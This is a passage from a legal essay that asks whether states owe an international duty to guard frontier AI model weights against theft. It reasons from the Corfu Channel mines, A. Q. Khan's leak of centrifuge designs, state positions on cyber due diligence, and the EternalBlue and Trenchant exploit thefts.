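Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life, which obliges a state to protect people from private actors as well as from its own agents. The UN Human Rights Committee extends this duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to dangerous activities such as running a waste site, and requires states to regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of such activities. For harm abroad, Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for damage to people outside its territory if the activity that caused it originated inside.

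They write about extinction through a loss of human control and do not argue for a duty to prevent theft. Their reasoning extends fairly naturally to such a duty, and theft may even be the easier case, because scientists disagree about whether AI could end humanity, whereas everyone accepts that hackers steal valuable files. A claimant would rely less on precaution and could argue that the theft and misuse of weights are reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The European court's mention of security is also unusually close to what such a claimant would want.

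The claim that precaution is a general principle is easier to challenge, even on the authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The ICJ held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof in the case before it. The ICJ has since gone further, applying the principle in full to climate change, according to UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN summary of the 2025 opinion. But that opinion also concerns the environment, so there is still no direct authority for extending the principle to AI.

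Some lawyers also read precaution as permitting, but not requiring, a government to restrict a risky technology before the science is settled. On that reading, a state could use precaution to defend strict security rules against a company or a trading partner, but a foreign victim could not use it to complain that a state had no such rules.

The right to life is harder to invoke across borders, because states owe human rights mainly to people within their jurisdiction. A hospital patient in another country is not obviously within the jurisdiction of the developer's government. The Inter-American Court's opinion supports a broader view of jurisdiction, but it was about environmental damage, and that court has no authority over most of the world. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in a similar way in *Duarte Agostinho*, a climate case that young people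 in Portugal had brought against more than thirty states. The argument from the right to life is therefore stronger for people in the developer's own country than for the foreign victims a claim between states would be about.

### If companies may publish weights

Governments allow companies to publish the weights of strong models, which anyone can download, including criminals. A state accused of tolerating poor security could reasonably ask why it is wrong to let a thief copy a model's weights if it is acceptable to let a company publish similar ones.

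Whether a stolen model can be shown to have caused a later attack depends on how similar it is to models anyone can download. In late 2026 the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a thief who steals a leading closed model temporarily gains abilities that no open model has. Suppose the theft happens in January and a company publishes an equally capable model in July. An attack in March may well be a result of the theft. By September the attackers could have used the published model, and the defendant would argue that the theft had made no difference. If the gap closed altogether, it would be very hard to show that any leak had caused harm.

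Open release also differs from theft in ways that matter when judging whether due care was taken. A developer that plans to publish a model can test it first and hold it back if it proves too dangerous. When a model is published, defenders get the same tool as attackers and know that attackers have it, so they can prepare in a way they can't after a secret theft.

No one has established that a state may allow every open release. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and says the law is unsettled on whether the American company is responsible for bad advice. Tran is discussing companies' liability, but the responsibility of states is no clearer. If a government let a company publish a model that could readily help people start an epidemic, other states might say that allowing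 the publication violated the no-harm principle. The government could therefore hardly defend its failure to stop the theft of a model by pointing out that it lets companies publish such models.

The objection does have force under customary law. States tolerate open release, which suggests that they do not regard the spread of weights as a wrong to one another, at least for models as strong as those companies now publish. Any duty to prevent theft would then plausibly apply only to models clearly more dangerous than these, and the threshold would rise as companies published stronger ones.

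A claimant state's own policy would matter too. The Trail Smelter arbitrators consulted an American case in which Missouri asked the Supreme Court to stop Illinois from polluting a river. The Court refused, partly because Missouri was doing the same thing. A state that lets its own companies publish a model would find it hard to complain that another state had let a thief take an equally capable one.

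## The Corfu Channel mines and the dispute over duties in cyberspace

If the no-harm principle does not cover stolen weights, a claimant could rely on a different customary duty, which the ICJ stated in the 1949 Corfu Channel case. The Court held Albania responsible for mines in Albanian waters even though nobody had proved who laid them. Many governments now say this duty applies to hacking, but others, including the United States and Britain, doubt it.

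### A minefield nobody admitted to laying

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north through the Corfu Channel, which separates Albania from the Greek island of Corfu. The British navy had cleared the route of mines in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Bay of Saranda, and the destroyer *Volage* struck another while towing the *Saumarez*. Britain counted 44 officers and men dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers entered Albanian waters and cut loose 22 moored mines of a German type.

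In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the International Court of Justice considered three British accounts of Albania's responsibility. The Court set aside the first, that Albania had laid the mines itself, because Albania had no navy and Britain produced no evidence. Britain's main argument was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two vessels a few days before the explosions. The Court found his evidence insufficient for "a charge of such exceptional gravity against a State".

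Britain's last argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The International Court of Justice agreed and found Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to its own summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

The Court held that Albania should have notified shipping of the minefield and warned the approaching warships. It based this duty on three general principles: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and a state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" to violate other states' rights. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania had time to act. Its lookouts reported the ships at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion, but the authorities did nothing to warn them.

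Lawyers usually cite the case for the third principle, often called the Corfu Channel principle. But Albania's lawyers had conceded that their government would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn the ships. As in the *Alabama* and Trail Smelter disputes, the losing state did not contest the duty itself. The freedom of maritime communication has no obvious counterpart for a software company. The judgment is strong authority that a state must warn others of a deadly danger it knows about on its own territory, but it settles much less about what else the third principle requires.

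### How the judges inferred knowledge

Albania said it had known nothing about the mines. The Court held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew, or ought to have known, what someone did there. It also held that control does not by itself shift the burden of proof, so Britain still had to prove its case.

A state cannot simply plead ignorance, however. It may have to explain, up to a point, how it used the means it had to investigate. The Court also recognized that a victim often cannot get direct proof from a place that another state controls exclusively. It therefore allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided they left "no room for reasonable doubt".

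Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behavior. Its forces watched the channel closely and had fired toward two British cruisers in May 1946. Shortly before the explosions, its lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the British found the minefield, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines, although laying them without its consent would have gravely violated its sovereignty. Unlike Greece, Albania did not set up an inquiry into the explosions.

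The rest of the evidence concerned what the lookouts could see. The nearest mine lay 500 meters from the shore, and the Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area. In January 1949 two of the experts went to Albania to test visibility from the coast. On a moonless night, observers at one lookout post clearly saw and heard a small ship with all its lights out. The experts concluded that coastguards keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying.

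The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government's knowledge. This was a finding of actual knowledge, as opposed to constructive knowledge, which a state has when it did not know but should have. The Court mentioned that possibility but did not base its decision on it, so a claimant who relies on constructive knowledge is asking a court to go further than this one did.

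### Does the rule cover hacking?

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" committed with information technology. This is close to the Corfu Channel principle, but the experts listed it as a voluntary norm. Governments have since published papers on what they think the law requires. *Due diligence*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, quotes many of these papers.

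| Government or body | Year | Binding in cyberspace? | Its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2019 | Yes | "an obligation in its own right" |
| France | 2019 | Yes | "a customary obligation for States" |
| Germany | 2021 | Yes | "applicable to the cyber context as well" |
| Japan | 2021 | Yes | "States have a due diligence obligation regarding cyber operations under international law" |
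| Costa Rica | 2023 | Yes | "this obligation applies online as it does offline" |
| African Union | 2024 | Yes | "an obligation of conduct, not an obligation of result" |
| Israel | 2020 | No | "does not, at this point in time, translate into a binding rule" |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | Not yet | "not yet State practice sufficient to establish a specific customary international law rule" |
| United States | 2021 | Doubtful | "has not identified the State practice and opinio juris" |

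*Opinio juris* is the belief that the law requires a practice.

Britain argues that states would not have called the norm non-binding if they had already accepted it as law. The argument has some force, but Canada, which is undecided, points out that agreeing on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding rule on the same subject. The American position is less negative than it first appears, because the United States also said that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". It did not explain why a state "must" do so if no general obligation exists, though it may have had the voluntary norm in mind.

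The two camps therefore disagree more about a government that never looked than about one that received a specific warning and did nothing. A claim over weights would probably concern a government that never looked.

### The count in 2026

CCDCOE names twelve states that endorse a binding duty, and papers it quotes from Austria, Costa Rica, Denmark, Ireland and Romania also describe a legal obligation. Counting each of the African Union's 55 members would bring the total to about seventy, but the Union's regional position is not the same as 55 national ones. South Africa, a member, told the UN in July 2026 that its national position was still developing.

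It said so at the first substantive session of the Global Mechanism, a new permanent forum. The forum replaces six rounds of expert groups and two working groups that had met since 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the debate on international law, the European Union's delegate says that over 100 states have now published positions, alone or jointly. These positions concern international law in cyberspace generally, so the figure doesn't measure support for a duty of due diligence. Members of the African Union and the European Union account for 82 of the states.

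The debate did not settle the question. The European Union included due diligence among the fundamental principles and rules that apply in cyberspace. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, listed it as a subject that still needed discussion. Israel warned against presuming that rules from the physical world apply the same way in the digital one, and Cuba called for a treaty. The forum's thematic groups are due to meet on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

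For weights, it matters which states doubt the duty as well as how many do. The United States is home to several leading frontier developers, and a court would hesitate to hold it to a customary rule whose existence it has questioned. China, home to the developers of the best open models, wrote in 2021 that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to be used for digital activities that undermine national security or interests, but it did not say whether it was describing existing law.

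### Several duties at once

The international lawyers Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias think governments are arguing about the wrong question when they dispute whether cyberspace has its own special rule. Their paper *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* (2021) describes a "patchwork" of existing duties, each of which requires care to prevent certain harms. If they are right, nobody has to prove that a special rule exists.

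In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) apply this approach to AI. They identify two duties that bind all states generally, alongside others in human rights law and the law of war. The first, the Corfu Channel principle, concerns acts contrary to another state's rights and applies only if a state knew or had reason to know of the act. The second, the no-harm principle, requires care whenever there is a risk of significant harm. Costa Rica's paper sets out both duties in much the same way.

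Coco and Dias disagree with Israel about how customary law applies to new technology. They regard the old duties as technology-neutral, so the duties cover a new technology unless something excludes it. Israel wants evidence of state practice in the new field. It argues that a government can control or at least oversee a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralized. That is a reasonable objection to making a state answer for every infected laptop. It is weaker against a duty to protect frontier weights, because a handful of large companies hold them and a government knows where to find those companies, as it does a power plant.

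The approach also has weaknesses. Coco and Dias argue that the no-harm principle reaches beyond physical harm, but the losses they cite, such as anxiety over possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people, can follow from a physical danger. These examples therefore do little to show that the principle covers a copied file. Coco and Dias also maintain that a state breaches the principle only if it fails to compensate the victim after the harm. A careless government could then avoid a breach by paying, which fits poorly with the International Law Commission's treatment of prevention as a duty in itself.

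Their examples of the two general duties involve people using AI, for instance to spread disinformation or recognize faces. Extending the duties from misuse of a model to theft of its weights is therefore an inference from their argument. The inference is easier to make under the no-harm principle, which concerns risks, than under the Corfu Channel principle.

### The risk of retaliation

A wider duty would also give states more grounds for **countermeasures**, which are normally unlawful acts that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoer meet its obligations. If a private gang hacks a hospital and no state has broken a duty, the victim's government cannot take countermeasures against any state. If the gang's host state owes a duty of due diligence, however, its carelessness may justify them. Jensen and Watts, in *Due Diligence and the US Defend Forward Cyber Strategy*, stress that breaches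 of due diligence entitle injured states to take countermeasures. Another essay on the subject is *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence: Gentle Civilizer or Crude Destabilizer?*

In *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021), Eric Jensen and Sean Watts urge the United States to accept a duty of due diligence, both in general and for cyber operations, partly because American allies are moving toward accepting it.

The danger of escalation is greatest when states disagree about what the duty requires. *Back to the Roots*, an article on neutrality and cyberspace, warns of escalation if an attack passes through a third state whose view of its duties differs from the victim's. Model weights would be a hard case because there is no agreed level of security for them. After an attack that used stolen weights, the victim's government could decide for itself that the developer's state had been lax, and then suspend a trade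 agreement or hack the developer's network.

Some states that support the duty limit when or how an injured state may respond to a breach. The Czech Republic speaks of responding to a "manifest" violation, and France says that a failure of due diligence does not justify the use of force. The Corfu Channel case also shows that an injured state's response can itself be unlawful. Britain tried to justify its minesweeping in November 1946 as self-help, but the Court unanimously held that the operation had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though it had uncovered the minefield.

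### Where the theft happens

Suppose a gang in one country breaks into a developer's network in another and copies the weights. It runs the model on rented servers in a third country and uses it to shut down hospitals in a fourth. The harm would probably be serious enough to trigger the duty, since the Czech Republic gives damage to healthcare facilities as an example. The Corfu Channel principle applies fairly naturally to the gang's country and to the country with the rented servers, if their governments know what is happening. The Dutch government says it could ask another state to shut down servers being used to attack the Netherlands, even if no state was behind the attack.

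The developer's country is in a different position. Governments mostly describe the duty as covering harmful activity that originates in their territory or passes through it. Here, both the intrusion and the attack on the hospitals start outside the developer's country. The theft takes place at least partly in that country, but it wrongs the developer, not the country with the hospitals.

A claimant might rely on the broad wording of the Dutch paper. The Netherlands applies the principle to the use of networks in a state's territory, wherever the user is, and the thieves use the developer's network. But the Netherlands also requires the activity to violate another state's right, and copying the weights does not obviously do that. The attack on the hospitals may, but it no longer uses the developer's network. The claimant would have to persuade a court to treat the theft and the attack as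 one operation. That would be easier if the thieves had chosen the hospitals before they took the weights, and much harder if they sold the copy to someone who thought of the attack a year later.

It makes little difference if the thief is an insider. An employee who copies the weights acts within the developer's country, so the theft originates there, but the victim is still a local company. The claim would be stronger if the gang rented its servers in the developer's country. The government might then have to stop the attack, but that duty would arise from the location of the servers, regardless of how well the developer had guarded the weights.

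The mines are a closer comparison in one way, because they lay in Albanian waters just as stored weights lie in one state's territory. Albania was responsible even though it did not have to send anything abroad. But the mines damaged ships in those same waters, whereas the hospitals are in another country.

### What the government would have to know

A government might learn about the danger in stages. In March its intelligence service reports that foreign hackers are interested in every frontier developer. In May an inspector finds that one company keeps copies of its weights on poorly protected machines. In June the service detects an intruder inside that company's network. In July it learns that a gang has a copy and is preparing to attack hospitals abroad.

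The report in March is almost certainly not enough to show knowledge under the Corfu Channel principle. If it were, "knowingly" would exclude very little, because every government with a frontier developer could be said to know that much. Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Norway all accept a binding duty but deny that it requires constant or general monitoring. Norway adds that there is currently no general obligation to prevent cyber operations.

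The inspector's finding in May makes a stronger case, but it probably still falls short. Ireland recognizes a duty to act before an attack, and gives the example of a state that knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to carry one out. Here the government knows of a weakness, but not of anyone exploiting it or intending to. Ireland also admits that states have no shared understanding of how far the duty to prevent attacks extends. A claimant with only the inspector's report would do better to argue from the no-harm principle, if it can overcome the requirement of physical consequences.

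By June the government has actual knowledge of an intrusion. That would meet even New Zealand's standard. New Zealand doubts that the duty binds states in cyberspace, but says that if it does, it should apply only when a state has actual knowledge. The government would have strong reason to help the developer expel the intruder. But the claimant would still have to connect the theft with a violation of its own rights.

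The government's position in July most resembles Albania's, because it knows of a specific danger to people it can warn. The claimant might then not need to show that anyone had used the government's territory against it, because the Court also relied on elementary considerations of humanity, which do not depend on where an attack is launched. This is the strongest claim that the Corfu Channel case supports, but it covers only the failure to warn after the theft and does not extend to the poor security that preceded it.

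If the government missed the intruder in June, the question would be whether it had constructive knowledge, meaning that it should have known. CCDCOE quotes Norway's view that a state is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known, easily detected malware than for missing a sophisticated new tool. This would favor a state whose developer was hacked by a leading intelligence agency over one whose developer lost its weights to an ordinary criminal using an old technique. Even in the criminal's case, the claimant would have to show that the government, and not just the company, should have noticed.

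Albania's close watch over the channel helped prove the case against it. Similarly, a government that monitored its developers' networks would find it harder to deny that it had seen an intruder. If only actual knowledge counted, governments would have a reason not to look. Counting constructive knowledge, meaning what a government should have known, weakens that reason, but only if the law also expects governments to monitor developers. Most governments that accept the duty in cyberspace have not accepted that it includes such monitoring.

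## A. Q. Khan's theft from a Dutch contractor

In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist at a private Dutch firm, gained access to secret designs for enriching uranium, and Pakistan used what he learned to build nuclear weapons. The case resembles a theft of weights more than the Corfu Channel mines do, because Khan took information that its owners wanted to keep secret. A treaty also obliged the Netherlands to protect that information. No court ruled on whether the Dutch government had broken the treaty, so any argument about its responsibility has to rest on the treaty's text and other cases.

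### How Khan reached the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in May 1972. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a consortium that enriched uranium for the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany. Urenco used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the rare uranium-235. Reactor fuel is 3 or 4 percent uranium-235. For a crude bomb, 15 to 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent are enough, according to Albright's *Peddling Peril*.

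Albright draws on the main official account, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005). Dutch civil servants wrote it in 1979, parliament debated an edited version in 1980, and ministries did not release the original until December 2005.

People from outside the three countries needed permission from the Joint Committee, which supervised the project for the three governments. FDO avoided asking for it by saying that Khan would do metallurgical research and see only less sensitive information. The Dutch security service, the BVD, ran a simple administrative check, in keeping with the job as described, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), a report by a committee of the Dutch lower house. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file, gives conflicting details of his clearance.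 It adds that a security officer had to retire for not informing the Joint Committee.

Khan soon saw far more than his job required. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there translating German centrifuge designs, in a building staff called the "brain box". FDO let him take papers home, where his wife, who had no clearance at all, translated some of them.

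### The warnings of 1975

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his help. The Dutch investigators thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him at FDO, but by 1975 he was reportedly sending centrifuge secrets to S. A. Butt, an official at the Pakistani embassy in Brussels.

That August Butt asked a company about frequency converters of a type that another firm had developed specifically for Urenco. The company became suspicious, and Urenco's Dutch partner heard about the inquiry. In the autumn the embassy sent a French firm an order evidently based on one of the partner's reports, and the partner's staff overheard Khan questioning suppliers at a trade fair in Basel. They told the economics ministry, and an official there told the minister, Ruud Lubbers, that there seemed to be a spy.

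Lubbers ordered the BVD to follow Khan but did not have him arrested, and FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work. The BVD found no clear evidence of espionage. Lubbers later admitted that he had not been thinking about the spread of nuclear weapons, and Albright writes that Lubbers saw Khan as a commercial threat to Urenco. Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975 and never returned to FDO.

Khan's colleague Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, also tried to raise the alarm. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) accepts that he twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 about a foreign colleague. He did not tell his story with a BVD officer present until September 1976, nine months after Khan had left. In a claim between states, the report to the ministry would be evidence of what the government knew, whereas Veerman's calls would show only the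 company's knowledge.

In Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), Lubbers also says the CIA asked the Dutch not to detain Khan in 1975 and again in 1986. According to a member who spoke in the Dutch lower house in January 2006, the justice minister replied that he knew of no source for this. If Lubbers is right, the United States could hardly complain that the Dutch let Khan go, but the CIA could not waive the rights of Britain and West Germany.

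### A conviction that did not last

Accounts differ on what Khan took. Laufer lists copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The Dutch economics minister said in 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, but did take knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. In the version of the inquiry that parliament received in 1980, the working group could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. A claimant state relying on that finding alone would have struggled to meet the standard of proof the ICJ had set for Britain in the Corfu Channel case.

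In November 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. The charge was attempting to obtain classified information, according to Iran Watch's *Abdul Qadeer Khan* (2004). An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not retry the case because Pakistan would not hand him over and they could not recover the papers. The reversal did not clear Khan, and neither court ruled on the Dutch state.

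Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By then Khan was selling centrifuge technology abroad. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) reports that the Dutch government admitted in January 2004 to "indications" that Urenco's technology had also reached Iran, North Korea and Libya. Khan confessed on television the next month, and the exposure of his network led to a UN Security Council resolution.

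### What the Netherlands had promised

The three partners had signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and it was in force when FDO hired Khan. An annex required each partner to take "all appropriate measures" to protect classified material and to meet minimum standards the partners had agreed (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge*, 1971). This is a duty of conduct, much like the one a claimant would want for AI weights.

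Article VI is stricter. Each partner undertook "to ensure" that the project's information would not help any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan counted as such a state because it had not exploded one before 1967. Read literally, this is a duty of result, so the Netherlands broke it when Pakistan used the designs, however careful Dutch officials had been. A tribunal might have required only the state's best efforts, as a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did in 2011 when it interpreted a state's responsibility "to ensure" that companies follow the rules.

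The annex also required a partner with "reasonable suspicion" that someone had disclosed classified material to tell the others "without delay". The case against the Netherlands looks strongest on this duty. By October 1975 the suspicion was serious enough to take Khan off centrifuge work, yet in December 1979 the British MP Tam Dalyell complained in Parliament that Britain and West Germany had apparently heard nothing for four years (Hansard 1979). When Dalyell asked for an explanation in January 1980, Margaret Thatcher said only that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far officials understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard 1980). It would have been a weak defence for the Dutch to say that the BVD had not shown that Khan obtained anything vital, because the treaty required partners to report a reasonable suspicion without waiting for proof.

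The duty to protect is harder to judge. FDO misdescribed the job, and a private firm's conduct is not normally attributed to the state. But the economics ministry was responsible for the project's security, and one of its officers granted Khan's clearance, so the state's own conduct was also involved. A government that leaves security to its AI developers may have played no comparable part.

Neither Britain nor West Germany appears to have made a legal claim. The treaty provided for arbitration, but any other partner could object on security grounds, so the Netherlands could perhaps have blocked it. The partners instead dealt with the matter through the Joint Committee, which agreed in June 1979 to review security and asked Urenco to report on how the three countries handled their classification rules. The governments' own security working group objected that this was its job, according to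 *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023). Hansard records that Thatcher voiced concern to the Dutch prime minister but declined to set up a joint inquiry with West Germany. In March 1980 she told Parliament that the Dutch government "deeply regret what has occurred" (Hansard, 1980).

Regret is not an admission of legal fault like the one Switzerland is said to have made after the Sandoz fire. The partners' decision not to bring a claim also does not show that the Netherlands had kept its promises, since they were in business with it and arbitration would have meant discussing secret machines. Still, because they brought no claim, a future claimant has no precedent to cite.

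### Does a foreign thief excuse the state that was robbed?

In the 2006 debate the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, admitted mistakes but denied that the Netherlands alone was responsible for Pakistan's bomb. He was surely right, since Khan's program drew on knowledge and goods from several countries. But under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can be responsible even if others are too.

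The articles treat the two states' conduct separately. If several states commit a wrongful act together, an injured state may hold each responsible, but a theft and a failure to prevent it are different acts. The Commission compares such cases to several states separately polluting one river, where each is responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations. Pakistan would be responsible for the theft if Khan acted under its direction or it later adopted his conduct as its own. The Netherlands would be responsible for poor protection and late warning.

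The Netherlands' responsibility might even be easier to establish than Pakistan's, because the Netherlands had made specific written promises. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, and lawyers disagree about whether customary international law does. Pakistan had also never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not breach that treaty by seeking a bomb.

The ICJ's 1980 judgment on the US embassy in Tehran is the clearest authority for holding a state to its own duty when others do the harm. Two treaties obliged Iran to protect the embassy. The Court found that Iran had failed to do so when militants attacked in November 1979, because the Iranian authorities knew of their obligations, knew from the embassy's calls for help that it urgently needed protection, and had the means to act, but did nothing. Iran's leader then endorsed the occupation, and from that point the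 Court treated the militants as agents of the state.

The attackers in Tehran were at first private people, so the judgment does not directly address a state's defence that another government robbed it. The Corfu Channel case helps fill this gap, because the Court awarded Britain its full claim against Albania even though Yugoslavia was suspected of a part in laying the mines. However, a claimant may not collect more in total than it lost, and a state that has paid may try to recover a share from the thief.

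A foreign intelligence service's involvement can still help the robbed state's defence, because it affects how much care would have been enough. If the service spent years and a great deal of money defeating good protection, the state may not have breached a duty of due diligence. The state might also plead *force majeure*, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes performance impossible, but spying on a valuable secret is to be expected.

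None of this would have helped the Netherlands much, because Khan asked to see things and people showed them to him. He didn't need to break in or use secret technology. A rule that excused every theft for a foreign state would protect governments from the consequences of lax security whenever the thief worked for such a state. For weights, the better question is whether reasonable security would have stopped the method the thief used. If a developer's employee could copy the weights unnoticed, its government has a poor defense, even if the employee worked for a highly capable intelligence service.

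### Who could complain

The 2001 articles reduce reparation when the injured state contributed to its own injury, whether deliberately or through negligence. Suppose a government steals weights from a foreign developer and loses control of its copy, and a gang then uses that copy against the government's own hospitals. The government's deliberate theft would reduce any compensation it could claim from the developer's state for failing to keep it out, probably to nothing.

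The same rule would affect a claim by the victim state against the state that stole from it. If the Netherlands had sued Pakistan, Pakistan could have cited Khan's 16 days in the brain box to argue that it owed less compensation.

A third state that had no part in the theft faces neither objection, but it must show that the robbed state owed it a duty. India had the most to fear from a Pakistani bomb, but the Treaty of Almelo gave India no rights. It would have had to establish a customary duty to guard dangerous technology. It would also have had to show an injury, which would have been difficult because Pakistan has never used a nuclear weapon. India's own bomb program would also have made the complaint awkward. A country whose hospitals had closed because of stolen weights could show an injury much more easily, but it would still have to establish a customary duty unless it had a treaty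 with the developer's state.

### Negligence as a deterrent

After the attacks of September 2001, some American writers wanted the United States to close that gap for nuclear material by threatening other states. In 2005 Anders Corr proposed a negligence doctrine, under which the United States would hold states responsible if terrorists used material those states had guarded carelessly. In 2006 the former diplomat Robert Gallucci suggested threatening retaliation against states that leaked weapons or material to terrorists, even inadvertently. Both were proposals for American policy and did not describe existing law.

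Such a policy punishes a state that was itself the thief's victim, but people in a third country are victims of both the thief and the robbed state. A negligence test also spares a state that took proper care. An order to pay compensation after a fair hearing might be a just response to carelessness, but a retaliatory military strike almost never would be.

The more serious objection is that a threat of punishment gives a government a reason to hide a theft, when it could help others most by disclosing it at once. Khan's case suggests that governments may keep quiet even without such a threat. Albright thinks Lubbers probably feared the reaction of his British and German partners and of a Dutch public increasingly hostile to nuclear power. The Treaty of Almelo offers a partial answer because it made reporting a separate duty. A court could treat silence as a separate wrong and count a prompt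 warning in the state's favor, so that the state would usually be better off admitting a theft than hiding it.

### Designs and weights

Even with the centrifuge designs, Khan needed more than two years, his own laboratory and a stream of imported parts, including 6,200 steel tubes, before Pakistan enriched any uranium. If the Dutch had warned their partners in October 1975, governments would have had time to alert suppliers and stop shipments. A thief with rented servers might be running a stolen AI model within days, so a warning could be useless even after a delay much shorter than four years.

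Centrifuge designs, however, stay dangerous for longer than model weights. In 2006 Brinkhorst explained that his government had removed details of suppliers and important components from the published inquiry because they would still amount to a kind of shopping list. Urenco's technology was still turning up in new countries 25 years after Khan left Amsterdam. Stolen weights lose much of their advantage within months as open models catch up, so most of the harm would probably come early.

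## Stolen hacking tools and the harm they did abroad

Stolen hacking tools are more like stolen weights than centrifuge designs are, because a thief can copy them in moments and use them almost immediately. In 2017 attackers used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. Governments blamed the attackers, and no government is known to have demanded reparation from the United States for losing the tool.

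### EternalBlue

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to break into a computer. The NSA's EternalBlue used a flaw in Windows, which the agency had kept from Microsoft for years so it could keep using the exploit. According to press reports, the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned it had lost EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch, an update that closes the flaw, on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Nobody has publicly established who took it from the NSA.

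WannaCry struck four weeks later, on 12 May. It was ransomware that locked a computer's files and demanded payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread between unpatched machines without anyone opening a file. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 reported no infection but were still affected, for example because they had shut down their systems as a precaution. Officials counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the true number at over 19,000. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in WannaCry, which stopped it from locking more machines.

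The health department later estimated that the attack cost the National Health Service (NHS) £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost output and £73 million in IT spending (Digital Health, 2018). This estimate is rough. Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* notes that it assumes the attack disrupted 1 percent of NHS services.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through the networks of international companies. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya used EternalBlue, but it also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to spread to computers that had been patched against the exploit. Some of the damage would probably have happened without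 the NSA's exploit.

### The manager who sold Trenchant's code

Trenchant, a unit of the US defense contractor L3Harris, is closer to an AI developer than the NSA is, because it is a private business. It sells exploits only to the US government and selected allies. Its former general manager, an Australian named Peter Williams, pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. He admitted taking eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, which the US Treasury has since identified as Operation Zero. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

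Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet, a strict precaution that a developer could hardly apply to a model that customers use online. Williams got around it by copying code onto a portable hard drive in Washington and Sydney, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025).

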